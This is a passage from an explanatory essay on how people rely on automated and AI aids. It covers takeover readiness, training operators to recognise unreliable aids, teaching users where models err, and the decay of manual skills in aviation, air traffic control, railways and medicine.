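One objection to waiting is that more people would die in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton question whether such estimates allow for the problems that automation causes its users. If "slightly safer" describes the car and its driver together, the estimate already includes failed takeovers, and the case for waiting is weak. But the estimate may be far too favourable if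 the phrase describes only the automation while it is working.

Evidence also suggests that some ways of sharing a task work better than others. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, people recovered faster when the aid only highlighted aircraft. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Participants responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer also released it. Both results count against the claim that everything between manual control and full automation is equally bad, though neither shows that sharing is better than manual control, and highlighting is close to the kind of help that Young and Stanton recommend.

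How much time a person has to take over also matters. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists and an AI shared the work with no apparent rise in missed cancers. A radiologist can study an image for as long as she needs, whereas a driver on a bend may have two seconds. The cliff-edge principle is persuasive for automation that can hand over a moving vehicle without notice, but much less so for work that can wait while a person catches up.

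### Judging one's own readiness

An operator deciding whether to take over has to consider her own condition as well as the aid's. When she is tired or has a heavy workload, the aid usually has to be performing worse before taking over is worthwhile, but she is also less likely to catch its errors if she leaves it on. If an air traffic controller's detection rate falls from 80% to 70%, she misses three of every ten errors the aid makes instead of two. When both choices are worse, she may do better to reduce the task, for instance by asking a colleague to take some of the aircraft.

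If there is time, she can do most of the second step before she switches. While the aid is still running, she can find the converging pairs and note which headings pilots are already following. Similarly, a driver can put down his phone, check the road and mirrors, and take hold of the wheel before he turns the automation off. His takeover time would be long, but he would be ready to drive. If there is no time, an action that is safe under most explanations of the problem, such as holding a steady course or slowing gently, gives her time to find out what is wrong.

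A controller's general record is only a rough guide to how ready she is now. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, differences between one failure and another for the same person accounted for 63% of the variation in whether people resolved a missed conflict and 85% of the variation in how long they took. Among the drivers facing silent failures, differences within each person also accounted for more of the predicted variation than differences between people (61% against 35%). A more direct check is for the controller to look away from the aid and name the pairs of aircraft that are converging. She isn't ready to take over if she can't do this, however skilled she is, and she also needs enough spare attention to act on what she knows.

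## Training people to recognise an unreliable aid

A controller may rely too much on her aid near storms for several reasons. She may not know how the aid predicts flight paths, or may never have seen it fail. She may underrate her own accuracy, or have stopped checking labels she knows to be doubtful. She may see that a label is wrong but be too out of practice to do the work by hand. Each problem needs different training, so general advice like that given to the doctors who used ChatGPT is not enough.

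### Explaining how the aid works

Explaining how an aid works is the easiest kind of training to provide, and a short explanation may help a lot. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It found that even a basic understanding of how such a system worked could improve users' performance dramatically. Lehner and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was, how long it lasted or whether it extended to new kinds of failure.

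In principle, an explanation of how an aid works should help operators anticipate failures they have never seen. A controller who has seen her aid fail only near storms, but knows how it projects flights, can also expect errors when a pilot turns back with a sick passenger. An explanation of a language model helps a lawyer less. Knowing that the model predicts likely words gives him a reason for general caution, but doesn't help him identify which clause of a contract is wrong.

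Users may also have trouble getting an honest account of an aid's weaknesses. Lehner and colleagues thought that developers who wanted an aid adopted were unlikely to advertise them. An employer may have to find these weaknesses itself, by testing the aid on cases from its own work.

Even accurate information about an aid can make people too cautious. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people carry out a fast-paced surveillance mission with an AI partner. Some first read documentation about the AI, some trained alongside it, and the rest had no preparation. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated strategies for working with the AI sooner than the unprepared group. Those who had read the documentation did so fastest, but they also avoided risks and so missed out on high scores.

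The most useful information covered how the AI made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and time to explore. That seems sensible, since people can learn through practice how often a documented weakness matters. The experiment tested people on the mission they had prepared for, so it doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar failure or what they would remember a month later.

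### Letting people see the aid fail

Trainees can also learn about an aid's failures by experiencing them. In a 2008 process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw a fault-diagnosis aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, so people could still act on a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was too small to establish how many of these errors the training would prevent. Practice with wrong diagnoses may not help when the aid fails to report a fault, because the operator then has no diagnosis to check.

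Instructors usually have to make failures more common in training than they are at work. If an aid is right 98% of the time, about two-thirds of trainees who see 20 realistic cases will see no errors (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Planting four errors among the 20 ensures that everyone sees some, but trainees who take that rate as typical will expect the aid to be right in only 80% of cases and may waste time checking correct labels in settled weather.

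An instructor can reduce this problem by telling trainees the aid's real accuracy and planting errors in the situations where real ones occur. Most of the controller's planted errors should involve a pilot leaving the planned route near a storm. Errors scattered at random would make her doubt the aid in general without teaching her when it is likely to be wrong.

### Learning one's own accuracy

To rely on an aid selectively, people also need to know how well they would do without it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) studied this with students who judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The students knew that the algorithm aiding them was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images, so they had to learn when their own judgement was poor.

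In the second of three experiments, 162 students could press a key to request the algorithm's advice, which took one second to appear. Some had practised only on easy images, and others on easy and then hard ones. Both groups requested advice on about 8% of the easy images. On the hard images, students who had practised on them requested it 40% of the time, and the others 30%. Practising on hard images had not made students better at detecting the motion, so it probably worked by showing them how often they were wrong.

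The students still used the algorithm too little. They were right on about 95% of easy images, but only 53% of hard ones in training. Half the test images were easy and half were hard, so the approximate scores for different approaches are:

| Approach | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% |
| Never use it | 74% |
| What students achieved | 78% |
| Use it on every hard image and no easy ones | 82.5% |

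By this estimate, the students gained about half of what selective reliance could have given them. Telling students the best strategy did not clearly help. In the third experiment, half of the 65 students were told they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the algorithm selectively on them. After each block, they also saw how much better or worse they would have done by following this advice. They requested help on 56% of hard images, compared with 47% for the other students, a difference that could be due to chance.

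Liang and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to get better at the task themselves. This may explain an odd result in the second experiment. Among students who had practised only on easy images, those who saw their scores after each block requested less advice than those who didn't (15% against 24%). They may have compared their scores with their earlier ones rather than with the algorithm's 70%. An employer who shows operators their own accuracy should therefore also show them the aid's accuracy on the same kind of case.

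Some requests on easy images may also have been sensible, because a student who was sure of the answer could make one to test the algorithm. An operator can similarly test an aid by occasionally giving it a problem she has already solved.

All the students knew the algorithm's accuracy, so these experiments can't show how much that knowledge contributed to their selective reliance. They also took the test straight after training, with the same kind of images and an algorithm whose reliability never changed. The experiments didn't test whether students would have noticed a new weakness in the algorithm or remembered their own limits a week later.

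### Practising good habits

An operator may know that she should check an aid and still not do it. One remedy is to require good habits for a while and hope that they persist. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried this with people who watched ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later, they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

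Once the trained participants had a choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of having an aid. To do that, the researchers would need to compare trained and untrained people who all had the aid. The drop in evidence collection suggests that briefly requiring a habit may not establish it. But collecting less might also be reasonable if the last pieces of evidence weren't worth the time they took.

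Patton and colleagues conclude that short exposure to good practice is promising for people who want to decide for themselves when to use automation. Their results concern choices made with the same aid in the same task. Researchers would have to bring people back after several weeks to find out whether the habit lasts, and change how the aid fails to find out whether it transfers.

### Teaching people where an AI model goes wrong

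Some researchers have tried to automatically find the weaknesses of machine-learning models and then teach users about those weaknesses. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught with selected examples. They assumed that a person who learns from one example whether to trust a model will apply the lesson to similar cases, so their program chose the examples whose lessons would prevent the most errors when applied this way.

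For each example, participants answered a question about a passage from Wikipedia and then learned the right answer, the model's answer and whether they should have used the model. They also saw words typical of similar cases and two contrasting examples that helped show how far the lesson extended. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words. The model was simulated and was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

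Only 25 of the 50 people taught this way wrote the right rules. Others wrote, for example, that the model was "good at people" when it was good at musicians. Those who found the right rules later scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though this may be because they were more careful people. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as an untaught group's 57.6, but the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the model's answers before deciding whether to use them.

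The researchers also compared scores on topics that the lessons had not covered. The taught group scored 70.9 and the untaught group 72.9, with margins of error of more than 10 points, so there was no sign that the lessons helped with new topics. However, the researchers had assigned the model's strengths to topics at random, so people could not infer from its skill at music whether it was good at politics. A real model's weaknesses may have common causes, in which case learning about some of them could help people predict others.

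Since so many people had found the wrong rule, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a program write the rules. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and record the model's answers, people's answers without it, and when people choose to rely on it.
2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together.
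3. Search for a region of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they relied on the model more, or less, than they do now. In most cases in the region, the same choice should be best. Repeat the search to find more regions.
4. Give a language model examples from inside and outside the region, and ask it to describe the difference. Then find an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and ask for a better description.
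5. Teach each region with an example. The person answers, learns whether they and the model were right, and then sees the rule, both accuracy rates for the region and more examples.

The fourth step keeps the rules from being too broad. For one set of road images, the first description covered highways at night in various kinds of weather but left out that the highways were empty. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description specified a clear, uncongested highway. In the final step, people also repeat any lesson whose example they got wrong.

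Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with 50 people in each experimental condition. In the first task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images with a model's help. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
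| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points on traffic lights but made no difference on exam questions. The exam task probably left less room for improvement. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the people, so there were fewer questions on which they could gain by rejecting its answer. Its explanations also sometimes stated that it could not determine the answer, which already warned people that it might be wrong.

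The traffic-light result is weaker evidence for the way the method finds and describes regions. Another group scored 80.4% after simpler lessons that used regions from an older method and gave no rules. The two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the simpler ones may have worked just as well. However, only the researchers' own lessons produced a statistically significant improvement over no lessons.

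*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) re-examines why teaching people about language models' errors has often failed to help. The paper grouped the questions in two datasets by existing labels and found sizeable groups on which a model was prone to error. This showed that the failures were not due to a lack of teachable patterns in the errors. The paper concludes that better automatic ways of finding such patterns are needed.

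They also questioned how researchers measure success. In their user study, teaching improved people's ability to anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but not the accuracy of people and model together. This can happen because knowing where a model is weak, like seeing a low confidence figure, helps only if the user can do better there or check the answer. Training lawyers to spot a model's weak areas therefore makes most sense if they also have time to check its work in those areas.

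In the two studies by Mozannar's teams, people took the test soon after the lessons, and the traffic-light images and exam questions they were tested on came from the same collections as the teaching examples. Such lessons may also go out of date before people forget them, because an update can change where a model makes errors.

### What years of experience add

Railway signallers in Britain have worked for decades with software that sets routes for trains. It follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on their knowledge of the system to judge when to step in. When they do, they tend to disable it on one section of track or set a route themselves before the software does. They rarely turn it off completely.

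Researchers watched experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes and compared their behaviour with their answers to a questionnaire on trust. Understanding the automation was the strongest factor in the signallers' trust, whereas in laboratory studies trust depends mostly on how reliable and competent the automation is.

The difference may come partly from the setting. An experimenter can make an aid 60% reliable for one group and 90% for another, but safety-critical railway equipment has to be reliable everywhere. When reliability hardly varies, it can't explain much of why some people trust the aid more than others. The signallers also had years to learn how the system made its choices, while a student in a laboratory may have an hour.

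Some experienced signallers intervened much more than others, even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Trust also differed between those who intervened more and those who intervened less. The study can't show who was right, because it did not measure whether each intervention helped the trains. It also can't show that understanding the software causes trust, since signallers who trust it may use it more and so come to understand it better.

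Experienced signallers are still the best evidence that understanding can last, since they used theirs every day. But they might not recognise a failure they had never seen. An employer could test this by adding a new fault to a simulator and comparing experienced signallers with recent trainees.

### Keeping manual skill

A controller who recognises an unreliable aid still needs the skill to do its work. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. Skill loss was close to zero immediately after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

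Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these skills to regain an understanding of their situation after the automation stops.

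Handling skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. This larger study measured deviations from the path closely enough to detect a decline that might not look serious to an instructor.

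Skills may also decline quickly once people start using an AI aid. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

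In 2013, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload is low. In a 2022 circular on flightpath management, it advised airlines to maintain manual flying skills through both training and everyday operations. Practice on quiet flights is safe, but it doesn't prepare pilots for a confusing failure at night, which they should practise in a simulator. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to train in flying manually without reliable airspeed readings, the problem the crew of Air France 447 faced.

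Rehearsing a failure in a simulator doesn't guarantee that a pilot will handle it well in flight. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had practised, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the events were presented as they had been in training, but less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. If instructors always present a failure at the same point in the same exercise, pilots may learn to recognise the exercise rather than the failure. Varying when and how the failure appears would give them better practice at noticing it.
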